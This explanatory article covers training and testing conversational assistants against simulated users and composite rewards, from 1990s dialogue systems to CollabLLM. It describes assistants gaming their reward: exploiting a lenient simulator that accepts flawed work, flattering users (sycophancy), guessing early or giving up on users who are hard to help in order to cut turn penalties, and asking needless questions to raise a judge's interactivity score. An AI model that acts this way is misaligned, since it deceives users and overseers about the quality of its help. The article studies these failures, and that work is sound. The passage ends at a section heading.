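# Over-optimising conversational assistants for simulated user satisfaction

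## How assistants are trained and tested on simulated users

A conversational assistant is a program that answers questions, drafts text or carries out tasks in conversation with a person. Most assistants now run on a large language model, a program trained on an enormous amount of writing to continue a text. Developers need conversations to test and improve an assistant, and they increasingly use a second program, called a simulated user (also a user simulator or user model), to play the human. The simulated user makes a request, responds to the assistant's replies and eventually ends the conversation. Developers score these conversations, and in training they adjust the assistant to raise its scores.

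Developers use the score as a stand-in for how well an assistant serves people. An assistant trained over thousands of conversations with one simulated user and one scoring rule may become very good at earning points from that pair without getting better at helping anyone. Researchers call it over-optimisation when the score keeps rising while the quality of help stalls or falls.

Developers build simulated users in two main ways. The quicker way is to instruct an ordinary assistant model to act as a person, which gives a role-played simulator. The slower way is to train a model on what real people have typed to assistants, which gives a trained simulator. *Quantifying the Utility of User Simulators for Building Collaborative LLM Assistants* (Suh, Raj and colleagues, 2026) describes role-play as the usual choice because it is simple and needs no human data. In *User Simulation in the Era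 of Generative AI*, Balog and Zhai (2025) set the field the ideal of a program that can reproduce every action a particular user might take on a particular task with a particular system. Neither kind of simulator comes near this ideal, but it may not have to. A crude simulator is enough to catch an assistant that forgets the date halfway through a booking, though the simulator must meet a higher standard when the assistant also trains against it.

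### Why developers simulate users

Real people are slow, cost money and get tired, and they are hard to reuse. A developer who changes one line of an assistant's instructions would like to test the new version on the same customers with the same problems, but a person who has already solved a problem can't come to it fresh the way a program can. *Demystifying evals for AI agents*, a 2026 guide from Anthropic, the company behind the Claude models, lists speed, full reproducibility and no effect on users among the advantages of automated tests. It also lists the drawback that these tests can create false confidence when they don't match how people really use the product.

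Safety is another reason to use simulated users. Early in training, an assistant may say almost anything, and simulation keeps it away from people until it has improved. Gao, Galley and Li (2018) point out in *Neural Approaches to Conversational AI* that even with a finished product, experiments on actual customers risk giving them a bad experience and disrupting the service.

Many companies have recorded conversations in bulk, but each recording shows only how one conversation went. If the assistant in training replies differently at the second turn, the log doesn't show how the person would have responded. *Effects of the User Model on Simulation-Based Learning of Dialogue Strategies* (Schatzmann, Stuttle and colleagues, 2005) makes a similar point about flight-booking systems, noting that recorded dialogues are rarely numerous enough to cover the possible strategies and may not include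 the best one. A simulated user can respond to whatever the assistant says.

### The training loop

In each round, the simulated user starts with a goal that the assistant cannot see. Google Cloud's *Simulate agent behavior*, a manual page for developers, calls the hidden instructions a "conversation plan", which covers what the simulated user wants and how it should react to certain questions. Suh and colleagues create goals by having a language model summarise what people wanted in real recorded conversations. Hiding the goal makes the simulation realistic, because people seldom put everything they want into their first message.

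The two programs then take turns until the simulated user ends the conversation or they reach a turn limit, which is five by default at Google Cloud.

Developers then score the conversation. A simple program can check some things, such as whether a refund went through or how many turns the conversation took. For the rest, developers use an LLM judge, a language model that reads the transcript and grades it against written instructions. Suh and colleagues use two judges, each of which gives a whole number from 0 to 10. The average is the reward, the number that training is meant to increase. Both judges receive the user's hidden goal, so they can check whether the assistant worked it out.

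Developers often want several things at once. Anthropic's guide gives the example of a support assistant that should resolve the ticket, do so in fewer than ten turns and keep an appropriate tone. A composite score combines such goals in a weighted sum, as in CollabLLM, a training method whose reward combines goal achievement, efficiency and engagement. Efficiency means how little time or effort the conversation takes from the user, usually measured in turns, words or minutes. Engagement can mean either a judge's rating of how involving one conversation was or how much and how often people come back.

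In an invented example of how the composite score is calculated, the simulated user's hidden goal is to shorten a job application letter to 200 words, because the online form cuts off the rest, and to keep the paragraph about night shifts. The simulated user first asks only for a shorter letter. The assistant sends 190 words without the night-shift paragraph. The simulated user asks for the paragraph back, and the assistant restores it, which brings the letter to 230 words. The simulated user calls it perfect and ends the conversation. Suppose the judge gives 0.7 out of 1 for the goal, since the paragraph is there but the letter is too long, and 0.8 for engagement. The efficiency penalty is 0.1 per assistant reply, or 0.2 in total. If engagement has a weight of one half, the composite score is 0.7 + 0.5 × 0.8 − 0.2 = 0.9.

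The last step, reinforcement learning, trains the model by scoring its attempts. A language model picks its words partly at random, so the same opening message can lead to different conversations. In another run, the assistant might first ask about the word limit and anything that has to stay, then deliver 198 words with the paragraph in place. The goal earns 1.0, engagement is again 0.8, and the penalty for two replies is again 0.2, which makes 1.2 in total. In a third run, the assistant might praise the letter, chat warmly about nursing and end up at 230 words, which earns 0.7 for the goal, 1.0 for engagement and 1.0 in total. The average of the three runs is about 1.03. The training algorithm then changes the model's internal numbers slightly, so that the replies in the 1.2 run become more likely and those in the other two less likely. GRPO, the algorithm Suh and colleagues use, is based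 on this comparison of each run with its group's average. The process repeats over many tasks. The algorithm receives only one number for each conversation, with no indication that asking first was a good idea, so it reinforces whatever tends to go with a high score.

Phan, Huynh and colleagues (2026), in *MIMESIS*, put the aim into a formula. Written a little more simply, training looks for the settings θ of the assistant that maximise

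$$J_{\text{sim}}(\theta) = \mathbb{E}\,[R(c, \tau)]$$

Here *c* is the task, τ is the whole conversation, *R* is the reward, and $\mathbb{E}$ is the average over tasks and over the conversations that the assistant and the simulated user produce together. Training doesn't change the simulated user, but the simulated user writes half of every conversation, so its behaviour affects which assistant behaviours raise the average reward.

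For a test, developers run the same loop and stop after the scoring.

### Where the score and the user's interest come apart

A reward of this kind is a proxy, a measurable stand-in for what developers want. Proxies are hard to avoid because nobody can write down in full what makes a conversation good for someone. The older technique of reinforcement learning from human feedback uses one too. Developers collect people's preferences between answers, train a "reward model" to predict them, and then train the assistant on the predictions (Lambert, 2025, *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*). *The Indispensable Role of User Simulation in the Pursuit of AGI* (Balog and Zhai, 2025) treats such a reward model as a user simulator whose workings nobody can inspect.

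*Goodhart's Law in Reinforcement Learning* (2023) describes how optimising a proxy usually affects the real objective. At first both improve, because they are correlated over the range of behaviour where training starts. Past some point they diverge, and further optimisation makes the real objective worse. LOGIGEN, a case in which an agent learned its simulator's habits, has a curve of this kind. In the letter example, the assistant first makes real improvements by learning to read the request, shorten the text and put back what it dropped. Once it has done all that, it can raise its score further only where the score and the applicant's interest differ. With simulated users, they differ in four places.

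The simulator does not behave like a person. The simulated user called a 230-word letter perfect, but a real applicant with a 200-word limit would have complained, and the assistant would have had to shorten it. *Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks* (Zhou, Sun and colleagues, 2026) calls this the behavioural gap. *From Static Context to Calibrated Interactive RL* (Wang, Yuan and colleagues, 2026) describes how an assistant proposes a badly flawed edit to a document and the simulator accepts it with a compliment. Over many rounds, the assistant learns to rely on the simulator's leniency instead of doing the work. This is known as gaming the simulated user, which means raising the reward by exploiting errors or habits that real people do not share.

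Wang and colleagues also prove a limit on how much this can distort the score. Let $J_{\text{real}}$ be the average score an assistant would earn with real people under the same reward, *H* the number of turns, $R_{\max}$ the largest reward (positive or negative) that one turn can bring, and $\delta_i$ the difference between the simulator's likely responses at turn *i* and a real person's. Then

$$|J_{\text{real}} - J_{\text{sim}}| \le R_{\max} \sum_{i=0}^{H-1} (H-i)\,\delta_i$$

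In a conversation of *H* turns, an error at the first turn counts *H* times, because every later turn continues a conversation that a real person would not have had. If the error is the same size δ at every turn, the total is 15δ for five turns and 55δ for ten. These are upper bounds, so the actual distortion may be much smaller. But the formula assumes a fixed assistant, whereas training changes the assistant to score higher, and it can do so by reinforcing behaviour that leads the simulator to make mistakes in the assistant's favour. A simulator that seldom errs in ordinary conversation could therefore err a great deal in the conversations that a heavily trained assistant steers towards.

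**The judge does not grade as a real user would.** The judge gave 0.7 to a letter that may be worth nothing to the applicant, because the form will cut it short. Zhou and colleagues rightly treat this "evaluative gap" separately from the gap in behaviour, since either can occur without the other. For example, a simulated user might object exactly as a person would, but the judge might still give the conversation a high mark for its friendly tone. Anthropic's guide recommends checking LLM judges closely against human experts for this reason.

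**The weights trade off qualities wrongly.** Suppose the simulator and the judge are both faultless. In the letter example, the careful run beats the chatty one by 1.2 to 1.0 when engagement has a weight of 0.5, but loses by 2.4 to 2.5 when the weight is 2. The order flips at 1.5, and the transcripts don't show whether the right weight is above or below that. *Reward Hacking as Equilibrium under Finite Evaluation* (2026) predicts that, in general, a system will put too much effort into any quality that the reward weights above its true value, and will most neglect the qualities that nobody measures. Even the sign of a weight can be in doubt. Gao and colleagues note that developers try to reduce the number of turns in an assistant that completes tasks and increase it in a companion chatbot. If an assistant does both jobs, there are reasons both to reward and to penalise extra turns.

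**Real users also approve of, or stay for, responses that do not serve them.** The applicant may well enjoy hearing that the letter is moving, give the response a thumbs-up and come back the next day, without ever learning that the letter's second paragraph undersells ten years of experience. This habit of telling users what they want to hear at the expense of accuracy or their interests is called sycophancy. *Reward Hacking as Equilibrium under Finite Evaluation* traces it to raters who struggle to tell "correct but uncomfortable" answers from "incorrect but pleasing" ones. A reward built on their ratings will then put too much weight on satisfaction, even when no simulator is involved.

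### What a more realistic simulator can repair

Greater realism can fix the mismatch in behaviour between simulated and real users. If every $\delta_i$ in the formula is zero, $J_{\text{sim}}$ equals $J_{\text{real}}$. But both are calculated with the same reward, so the equality means only that the assistant would score as well with people as with the simulator, even if the reward is for the wrong thing.

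A realistic simulator can also help with grading, because it can indicate how a user would take each reply. Phan and colleagues train theirs partly on conversations in which people reported why they wrote each message and what they thought of the responses. Their simulator writes a private thought before each message, and a separate "coach" program turns those thoughts into guidance for the assistant. The thoughts are still a model's guesses at how a user would react, though, and a user may like a reply that doesn't help them.

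The developer still has to set the weights by judging how much of a user's time a pleasant conversation is worth, however closely the simulator imitates users. Greater realism may even worsen the problem of people's own misplaced approval, because the better a simulator reproduces people who like flattery, the more reliably training on it will reward flattery.

### Why the training simulator makes a poor test

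Testing a trained assistant with the same simulated user it trained on cannot reveal the simulator's errors in behaviour. If the simulator wrongly accepts letters of 230 words, the assistant learns that this length is acceptable, and the same simulator accepts it again in the test. The assistant does well because of the error. New tasks do not help much, since the same simulator judges those letters too. As Schatzmann and colleagues put it, "the model is being tested on the training data". Such a test can still show that the assistant has learned to satisfy this simulator, and that it copes with tasks it has not met before.

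A cross-simulator test, which uses a simulated user that played no part in training, is better. It exposes the habits that the two simulators do not share, so it is weakest when similar assistant models play both, because they probably share many habits. The same precaution makes sense for judges. In one of their evaluations, Suh and colleagues use three grading models that had no part in the training.

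The direct check is to test whether gains with simulated users also appear with real ones. This brings back the expense and delay that simulation was meant to avoid, and what it shows depends on what the developer asks. If the developer asks people only which assistant they liked better, the trial can reveal that the simulator behaved unlike them, but not whether the assistant they liked was good for them.

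## Early dialogue systems: task success minus the cost of talking

Long before large language models, developers combined task success and the effort of talking in a single score. In the 1990s, research groups built telephone systems that gave out train times or booked flights. Each system filled in a form whose blanks, such as the departure city or the day of travel, researchers called slots. The speech recogniser often misheard callers, so designers had to decide how much checking callers would put up with. A system could confirm each answer with a question such as "Did you say Torino?", which took time. Or it could mention Torino in its next question and leave the caller to object, which was faster but let more mistakes through.

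### Fitting the weights to callers' ratings

Walker, Litman and colleagues (1997), in *PARADISE*, began with two train timetable systems that differed in this way. Earlier researchers had found that the system with explicit checks succeeded more often but took about twice as long, and they had no means of deciding which mattered more. Walker and colleagues proposed to ask callers how satisfied they were and to work backwards from the ratings to the weights. Their formula for performance is

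$$\text{Performance} = \alpha\,z(\kappa) - \big(w_1\,z(c_1) + w_2\,z(c_2) + \dots\big)$$

Task success is κ, the share of slots that end up with the right value, corrected for lucky guesses:

$$\kappa = \frac{P(A) - P(E)}{1 - P(E)}$$

Here *P(A)* is the share of correct values and *P(E)* the share expected by chance, so κ is 1 when every value is correct and 0 when the results are no better than guessing. The costs $c_i$ can include the number of utterances in the conversation, or the number used to repair misunderstandings. The function *z* converts each quantity to a number of standard deviations above or below its average, which puts success and costs on the same scale. Linear regression then finds the weights α and $w_i$ that best predict the callers' ratings.

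Walker and colleagues illustrate the method with invented data for 16 callers, eight for each system. The regression gives success a weight of 0.40 and repairs a weight of 0.78. The total number of utterances drops out because it correlates closely with the number of repairs. The system with explicit checks is more successful, with an average κ of 0.83 against 0.66. But its conversations contain 27 repair utterances on average, against about 10 for the quicker system, so it scores −0.44 overall, against 0.44 for the quicker system. With so few callers, the difference falls just short of statistical significance.

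Walker and colleagues note that once developers have the weights, they can predict satisfaction from the record of a conversation and stop asking callers about it. The paper also warns against applying a formula to other systems or tasks. This warning is especially relevant to optimisation, which tends to produce a system unlike any that the callers rated. To take an example that Walker and colleagues do not discuss, a system that named a train at random and hung up would have a κ of 0, and it would cause no repairs because the caller would never get to speak. Callers would hate it, but the formula from the invented data would give it a score of about 0.3, far above the system with explicit checks and not much below the quicker one. The score is high because, in the data used to derive the weights, every conversation with few repairs was also successful.

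Later evaluations of real systems suggested that task completion and accurate understanding may be the best predictors of satisfaction, so the heavy weight on repairs is specific to the example rather than typical of callers. *Task-oriented Dialogue Systems* (2021), a review, describes PARADISE as a common baseline but says it is no longer used in practice for more sophisticated chatbots.

### When hanging up is the best strategy

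PARADISE was a way to compare existing systems. In *A stochastic model of human-machine interaction for learning dialog strategies*, Levin, Pieraccini and Eckert (2000) treated designing a system as an optimisation problem, in which the developer sets the costs and an algorithm looks for the strategy with the lowest total cost. They modelled a conversation as a Markov decision process, in which the likely result of an action depends only on the current situation, such as which slots the system has already filled.

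Their teaching example is a system that has to get a day and a month from the caller. Each interaction costs $W_i$, including the one that closes the conversation. Each wrong value costs $W_e$, and each empty slot costs $W_f$. The system can ask for the whole date in one open question or for the day and month separately. The recogniser gets a value wrong with probability $p_o$ after the open question and with a lower probability $p_s$ after a separate one. *Dialogue Systems*, a set of lecture slides by Barzilay (2004), gives the expected cost of each strategy. The last two columns below add invented numbers, with $W_i = 1$, $W_e = 5$, $p_o = 0.3$ and $p_s = 0.1$.

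| Strategy | Expected cost | If $W_f = 3$ | If $W_f = 1$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Close at once | $W_i + 2W_f$ | 7 | 3 |
| Ask "Which date?", then close | $2W_i + 2p_oW_e$ | 5 | 5 |
| Ask for day and month separately, then close | $3W_i + 2p_sW_e$ | 4 | 4 |

When an empty slot costs 3, the system should ask two careful questions. When it costs 1, the system should say goodbye without asking anything. In general, closing at once beats the separate questions when

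$$p_s > \frac{W_f - W_i}{W_e}$$

If an empty slot costs less than one more interaction, the right-hand side is negative, and closing at once costs less than asking the two questions, even with a perfect recogniser. An algorithm that arrives at this strategy has correctly found the conversation with the lowest total cost under the costs it was given. In an example this small, a developer would notice the absurd result and raise $W_f$, but the same trade-off is harder to spot in a larger system that gives up on only some of its users.

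KB-InfoBot, a text assistant that helps people find a film in a database, had a reward of this kind. Dhingra, Li and colleagues (2016), in *Towards End-to-End Reinforcement Learning of Dialogue Agents for Information Access*, trained it on a simulated user with a particular film in mind. The assistant asks about details such as the actor and genre, and the conversation ends when it shows a list of results. It earns 2 points if the film is at the top and 0.4 less for each place further down, so fifth place earns 0.4. A film outside the top five counts as a failure and earns −1. The assistant also loses 0.1 points per turn, to encourage short sessions, and a conversation that runs past ten turns counts as a failure.

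Dhingra and colleagues do not work out what this implies for users who are hard to help, but the sum is short. Suppose that an immediate guess would certainly fail. An assistant that guesses anyway, after a single turn, scores −1 − 0.1 = −1.1. Suppose that ten turns of questions would instead put the right film at the top with probability *p*, and would otherwise fail. The average score is then

$$2p - (1 - p) - 10 \times 0.1 = 3p - 2$$

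This is higher than −1.1 only if *p* is above 0.3, so the assistant earns more by giving up at once on any user whose chance of success is below 30%. If five turns would be enough, the threshold falls to about 13%. If the questions could only bring the film up to fifth place, ten turns would be worth it only with a chance above 64%. Some people would gladly answer nine more questions for a one-in-four chance of finding their film and others wouldn't bother, but the reward is calculated the same way for both.

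An assistant can give up selectively only if it can tell early which users are hard to help. The trained versions of KB-InfoBot did not abandon users in large numbers, and they asked questions for three or four turns on average. But the results do show a loss of success in exchange for shorter conversations. On the largest database, with 3,523 films, Dhingra and colleagues compared a version that followed handwritten rules with one that had learned its strategy. Both looked up films by exact matching. The handwritten version found the film in 65% of conversations, took 4.84 turns on average and had an average reward of 0.42. The learned version found it in only 62%, but took 2.88 turns and had an average reward of 0.53. It tended to show its results as soon as the list was short, even if the list was wrong.

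Dhingra and colleagues attribute this haste to missing information, because exact matching gave the assistant no indication of how uncertain its reading of the user's words was. When they supplied that information, the learned version found the film in 68% of conversations on the same database and scored 0.62, against 66% and 0.51 for handwritten rules with the same information. The penalty for talking therefore encouraged early guessing in an assistant that could not tell when another question would help, but it did not make a worse assistant inevitable.

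### Learning from a simulated user

A system with few choices to make can learn from real callers. MIT's *Dialogue Systems* (2003), another set of lecture slides, describes NJFun, a telephone guide to activities in New Jersey. Its developers classified each point in a conversation as one of 62 situations. They collected 311 conversations in which the system made choices at random, such as whether to confirm an answer, and then calculated the best choice for each situation. Callers completed their task in 52% of the random conversations and in 64% of the 124 test conversations that used the calculated strategy. The reward was 1 for a completed task and 0 otherwise, with no penalty for length.

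Larger systems needed far more conversations than that. Levin and colleagues trained a system for air travel enquiries on a simulated user whose behaviour they had estimated from recorded conversations. After tens of thousands of simulated conversations, the system had learned a strategy that a sensible designer might have written. As Barzilay describes it, the system greeted the caller, asked questions to narrow the search and queried the database. If the query returned nothing, it asked which requirements the caller could relax. Then it presented the results and ended the conversation.

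Other developers wrote the simulated user's behaviour by hand. *The Hidden Agenda User Simulation Model* (Schatzmann and Young, 2009) presents a statistical version of the best-known design, the agenda-based simulator. The simulator starts with a randomly generated goal, such as a morning flight to London, and keeps a stack of the statements and questions it still has to produce. At each turn it outputs one or more items from the top. If the dialogue system misrecognises London as Lisbon, the simulator puts a correction on top of the stack and outputs it next. *A Survey on Recent Advances and Challenges in Reinforcement Learning Methods* (2022) contrasts this rule-based design with simulators that learn to generate a user's response from the conversation so far. Rules keep a simulated user's behaviour consistent with its goal, but they cover only the behaviour that their author thought of.

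Schatzmann and colleagues (2005) measured how much the choice of simulated user matters. They fitted three user models to 697 recorded conversations between 97 people and four handcrafted travel-booking systems. The simplest, a bigram model, picks each response by how often people gave it after the system's last action. It has no goal, so its responses can contradict each other from one turn to the next. The Levin model allows only sensible pairs of question and response, and the Pietquin model adds a simple goal, memory and level of satisfaction.

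They then trained a flight-booking strategy on each model for 100,000 conversations. The system had four slots to fill, each unknown, known or confirmed, and 256 possible actions, which makes 20,736 combinations of situation and action. Simple rules excluded the pointless ones. The reward was 20 points for filling and confirming all four slots, minus 1 point for every system action. The test score also gave credit for partial success, with 25 points for each slot filled and another 25 for each slot confirmed, minus 1 point per action.

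When tested on the model it had trained on, each of the three strategies beat every handcrafted system. Even the strategy from the bigram model scored 129.9, 20% above the best handcrafted system's 108.2. Schatzmann and colleagues then tested the strategies on the other models. With the Pietquin model, the bigram strategy's score fell to 62.9, well below those of good handcrafted systems. The strategies from the two better models still did well with the bigram model, but all three strategies scored about the same there, so a developer with only the bigram model could not have told the poor strategy from the good ones.

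The comparison with handcrafted systems is weaker than it looks, because those systems were scored on conversations with real people, while the learned strategies were scored on conversations with simulated users. It is also unclear from the bigram strategy's score of 62.9 with the Pietquin model how it would have done with real callers. The experiment does show that a strategy can score very well with one simulated user and fail with another that follows a goal more consistently. Schatzmann and colleagues would have preferred to test on people, but trials were expensive, so they experimented with scoring strategies against the recorded conversations.

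Dhingra and colleagues tested KB-InfoBot with volunteers from their own institutions. In each of 433 typed conversations, a volunteer received a target film and some facts about it, then tried to get the assistant to find the film. The learned version that took its own uncertainty into account succeeded 74% of the time, against 80% with the simulated user. Another version, which had also learned to interpret the user's words from its conversations with the simulator, had the highest success rate with the simulated user, at 83%, but did much worse with people, succeeding only about as often as the hasty version that relied on exact matching.

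Dhingra and colleagues trace this to the simulator's limited vocabulary. The assistant had learned to understand the simulator's phrasing, but real people used words it had never encountered. The version that kept handwritten rules for interpreting language could adapt less to the simulator. But when the researchers made the simulator's language noisier, the more adaptable version performed best, because it could learn from the noise. They therefore suggested starting with the safer, rule-based version and switching to the adaptable one after it had learned from enough conversations with real users.

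Finding out which kind of simulator trains assistants best requires comparing several. *How to Build User Simulators to Train RL-based Dialog Systems* (Shi, Qian and colleagues, 2019) compares six, which use different methods to plan what the user does and to put it into words. People rated the simulated conversations and also talked to the systems trained on the simulators. Both tests are useful because a simulator may produce convincing dialogue and still reward bad habits. Researchers have since made a similar comparison with language-model assistants, in a trial with 283 real people.

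## CollabLLM: rewarding goal achievement, efficiency and engagement together

Assistants built on large language models tend to answer an unclear request at once, guessing whatever the user left out instead of asking. *ClarifyMT-Bench* (2025), a study of how assistants handle such requests, found this tendency in ten off-the-shelf models. The models also got worse as conversations went on.

Wu, Galley and colleagues (2025), in *CollabLLM*, trace the fault to training. In reinforcement learning from human feedback, raters usually compare single replies. A reply that asks a question contains nothing useful yet, so one that looks finished tends to win, even if it rests on guesses. *Evaluating Multi-turn Human-AI Conversations*, a blog post about the method, explains that the rater never sees what the question would have led to later in the conversation. The project page, *CollabLLM* (2025),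 quotes the journalist Casey Newton, who asked OpenAI's Operator, an assistant that can use a web browser, for help with buying groceries. Newton expected questions about where to shop and what to buy, but Operator began by looking for milk in Des Moines, Iowa.

### Scoring a reply by what follows it

Wu and colleagues judge each reply by the conversation it leads to. In one of their examples, a user wants a Python function that splits a text file into words. One reply contains complete code that also converts everything to lower case and deletes common words such as "the", neither of which the user asked for. The other contains only questions, such as how the user wants to split the text and handle errors.

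An LLM judge that rates the helpfulness of single replies scores the first reply higher because it looks more complete. Testing the code gives both replies zero, since the first reply's code is wrong and the second has no code to test. But when a simulated user continues the conversation and answers the questions, the assistant writes code that does what the user wants, and the second reply gets a much higher reward.

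Wu and colleagues call this the multiturn-aware reward. Let $m_j$ be the assistant's reply at turn *j*, $t_{1:j}$ the conversation up to and including that reply, *f* a possible continuation, *g* the user's goal and $R^*$ the reward for a conversation. Then

$$\text{MR}(m_j) = \mathbb{E}_f\,[R^*(t_{1:j} \cup f \mid g)]$$

The average covers all the ways the conversation might continue. Nobody can simulate them all, so Wu and colleagues sample three continuations for each reply and average their rewards. To save computing time, they also limit each continuation to a look-ahead window, which is two turns in the main experiments.

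The window determines which consequences affect the reward. A question earns credit if the user's answer improves the conversation within two turns. But if an assistant asks a question every turn and the user loses patience at the seventh, the rewards for the first four questions will not reflect that loss of patience.

### What the reward adds up

The reward for a conversation is a composite score with three parts:

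$$R^*(t \mid g) = S - \min(\lambda N,\,1) + I$$

*S* is the task score, such as whether the final answer to a maths problem is correct. *N* is the number of tokens (words or pieces of words) the user reads and writes, and λ is the penalty per token. *I* is an LLM judge's rating of interactivity, from 0 to 1.

Wu and colleagues cap the length penalty at 1 to keep it in balance with the other parts of the reward. They set λ at 0.0001 for documents and 0.0005 for code and maths, so the penalty reaches its cap at 10,000 tokens for documents and 2,000 for code and maths. Beyond those lengths the penalty stops growing, so it no longer discourages an assistant from talking more to raise its interactivity rating.

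The formula puts no other weights on the three parts, so on maths problems, raising the judge's rating from lowest to highest adds the same reward as turning a wrong answer into a right one. verl's *Recipe* (2025), a version of the method for an open-source training library, also gives the task score and interactivity a weight of 1 each. It subtracts 0.0001 per token, and developers can change all three numbers.

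The judge's instructions describe interactivity mostly as asking questions. The top grade goes to an assistant that "asks all relevant questions" and addresses the user's needs clearly, and the lowest to one that asks few questions. In the example given for the top grade, the assistant responds to a query about climate change by asking whether the user wants specific examples or a general overview. Wu and colleagues also tell the judge to ignore correctness in this rating, so a conversation that ends in a wrong answer can still earn full marks for interactivity.

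The simulated user suits an assistant of this kind. Wu and colleagues prompt GPT-4o-mini, a small OpenAI model, to role-play the user. For writing tasks, they give it a finished article that represents what the user wants. They instruct it to make vague or incomplete requests at first, save effort, make occasional mistakes and supply details when the assistant asks for them. Asking this user a question is nearly always worthwhile, because the user has held something back and will answer. A real person might reply "just write it", or might not know the answer.

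### The gains in simulation

Wu and colleagues built three sets of tasks. In the first, the simulated user wants an article, and the task score is BLEU, which measures how many short word sequences the assistant's text shares with one of 100 real articles from the website Medium. The second has 600 programming problems, scored by the share of final programs that pass their tests. The third has 200 hard competition maths problems, and an LLM judge checks the final answers.

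CollabLLM first had GPT-4o play the assistant in 500 simulated conversations per task, ranked its possible replies by the multiturn-aware reward, and kept both the better and the worse ones. It then trained Llama-3.1-8B, a small open model from Meta, in four ways. The simplest was to imitate the better replies. The two most intensive were PPO, a standard reinforcement learning algorithm, and online DPO, which learns from pairs of better and worse replies. Both also generated new simulated conversations during training.

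The table compares these two versions with the untrained model and the same model instructed to ask clarifying questions. Each cell gives the task score in per cent, the assistant's average number of tokens per conversation and the interactivity rating on a scale of 0 to 100.

| Version | Documents | Code | Maths |
|---|---|---|---|
| Untrained | 32.2 / 2,490 / 46 | 9.3 / 1,590 / 22 | 11.0 / 3,400 / 44 |
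| Untrained, with instructions to ask | 35.0 / 2,180 / 62 | 11.0 / 1,510 / 34 | 12.5 / 2,900 / 46 |
| PPO | 38.5 / 2,000 / 78 | 14.0 / 1,350 / 41 | 13.0 / 2,590 / 52 |
| Online DPO | 36.8 / 2,000 / 92 | 13.0 / 1,310 / 52 | 16.5 / 2,370 / 60 |

Every measure improved, with Wu and colleagues reporting 18.5% better task performance, 13.3% more efficient conversations and 46.3% more interactivity. These are relative improvements over the better of the two untrained versions, averaged over the three tasks. In maths, for example, the share of problems solved rose from 12.5% to 16.5%, a 32% improvement.

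The averages in the table also allow a rough calculation of how much each part of the reward contributed. For documents, going from the untrained model to online DPO raises BLEU by 0.046 and interactivity by 0.46 on a scale of 0 to 1. The assistant writes 490 fewer tokens, which at 0.0001 each are worth 0.049. The whole gain is 0.555, and 83% of it comes from the judge's rating. The same calculation for all three tasks, with the paper's own penalties, gives these figures:

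| Task | Gain from task score | Gain from shorter conversations | Gain from interactivity | Share from interactivity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Documents | 0.046 | 0.049 | 0.46 | 83% |
| Code | 0.037 | 0.14 | 0.30 | 63% |
| Maths | 0.055 | 0 | 0.16 | 74% |

This shows how unequally three parts with nominally equal weights can contribute, although the rewards in training were calculated differently, over shorter stretches of conversation and with the user's tokens also counted. An assistant working only from a summary of an article will never reproduce the original closely, so BLEU varies within a narrow range, while the judge's rating can vary across most of its scale. BLEU would need about ten times its weight to contribute as much to the gain as interactivity did.

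The balance between the three measures affects which assistant scores best. PPO produced articles closer to the originals than online DPO did, with a BLEU of 38.5 against 36.8, and used the same number of tokens. But online DPO has the higher composite score, about 1.09 against 0.97, because its interactivity rating is higher. Whether it is the better assistant depends on whether people value the extra interactivity enough to make up for the lower BLEU.

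In maths, the shorter conversations do not affect the calculation, because the average conversation exceeds the 2,000-token cap both before and after training. Conversations still became about 1,000 tokens shorter on average. Some probably stayed under the cap, and the short look-ahead window would have kept more of them under it during training. These results show no sign that the assistant learned to exploit the cap by prolonging conversations.

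Wu and colleagues used GPT-4o-mini as the simulated user in both training and testing, so the tests could not expose habits that suit only this simulator. They name Claude 3.5 Sonnet as the judge of interactivity in the tests but do not name the judge used in training. Their appendix contains only one set of instructions for rating interactivity, so both judges probably applied the same standard, even if they were different models. The near-perfect interactivity rating of 92 for documents shows that the assistant learned to do what scores well under those instructions. BLEU and the programming tests are more independent evidence, because neither depends on a model's rating of the conversation.

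*Ask to Be Sure* (2026) partially replicates CollabLLM by applying its training to film recommendation, again with simulated users. On one set of conversations, the assistant's success rate rose from 21.5% to 26.6%, and the average number of turns it needed to reach the right film fell from 3.37 to 3.12. On a second set, the success rate rose from 25.4% to 30.0%.

The same paper also gives an example in which interactivity ratings barely reflect how useful a question is. Two replies to a request for a comedy were rated 0.9 and 0.8, but they scored 1.728 and 0.733 respectively on a measure of how much each reduced uncertainty about which film the user wanted. Training an assistant on the ratings would only slightly favour the first reply, even though it is much more informative.

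### Look-ahead or interactivity?

Wu and colleagues also used the document task to test which features of the reward mattered. They compared rewards that look ahead one, two or three turns with three that score only the immediate reply: a judge's rating of helpfulness, the task score alone, and the full composite score without look-ahead. The look-ahead rewards did better on BLEU, length and interactivity. Looking further ahead generally helped, and two turns gave a good balance between results and computation.

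This supports the central idea that a reply should get credit for what it leads to. But none of the versions combined look-ahead with a reward that left out interactivity. A question can be rewarded through the task score alone if the answer helps the assistant write better code two turns later. The experiment therefore cannot show how many questions the trained assistant asked because they were useful and how many it asked because the judge tended to score questions highly.

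A separate test includes cases where asking for clarification is unnecessary. It uses Abg-CoQA, a collection of short stories with questions about them, some clear and some ambiguous. In one story, a child visits the zoo with grandparents and then goes home for dinner. "Where did they go when they left?" could refer to leaving the zoo or to the grandparents' departure afterwards. The assistant should ask what an ambiguous question means and answer a clear one directly.

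Wu and colleagues gave this test to the version trained on programming with online DPO, without training it further. It asked for clarification on 53% of the ambiguous questions, up from 16% for the untrained model. But it answered only 72% of the clear questions directly, down from 90%, so unnecessary questions became almost three times as common. GPT-4o rarely asked for clarification. It did so on 15% of the ambiguous questions and answered 96% of the clear ones directly.

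Wu and colleagues average the two results with equal weight, which puts the trained model ahead of the untrained one by 63% to 53%. In real use, the comparison depends on how often people are ambiguous. If both kinds of mistake count equally, the trained model makes fewer of them only when more than about a third of the questions are ambiguous:

$$0.366\,s > 0.181\,(1-s) \quad\text{when}\quad s > 0.33$$

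Here *s* is the share of ambiguous questions, 0.366 is the improvement on them and 0.181 is the loss on clear ones. The mistakes may not be equally bad. An unnecessary question about a story wastes a few seconds, while a wrong guess about a medical question could do real harm, so for some uses the trained model would be better even if ambiguity were rare.

The interactivity rating is an obvious possible cause of the unnecessary questions, but the training tasks may contribute just as much. The simulated user was always instructed to begin vaguely, so the assistant had little opportunity to learn when a request needs no clarification. On the project page, Wu and colleagues say that asking is not always better than answering, and that repeated questions without progress waste the user's time. For the look-ahead reward to teach the assistant when not to ask, training must include enough conversations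 in which a question brings no benefit.

### The trial with 201 people

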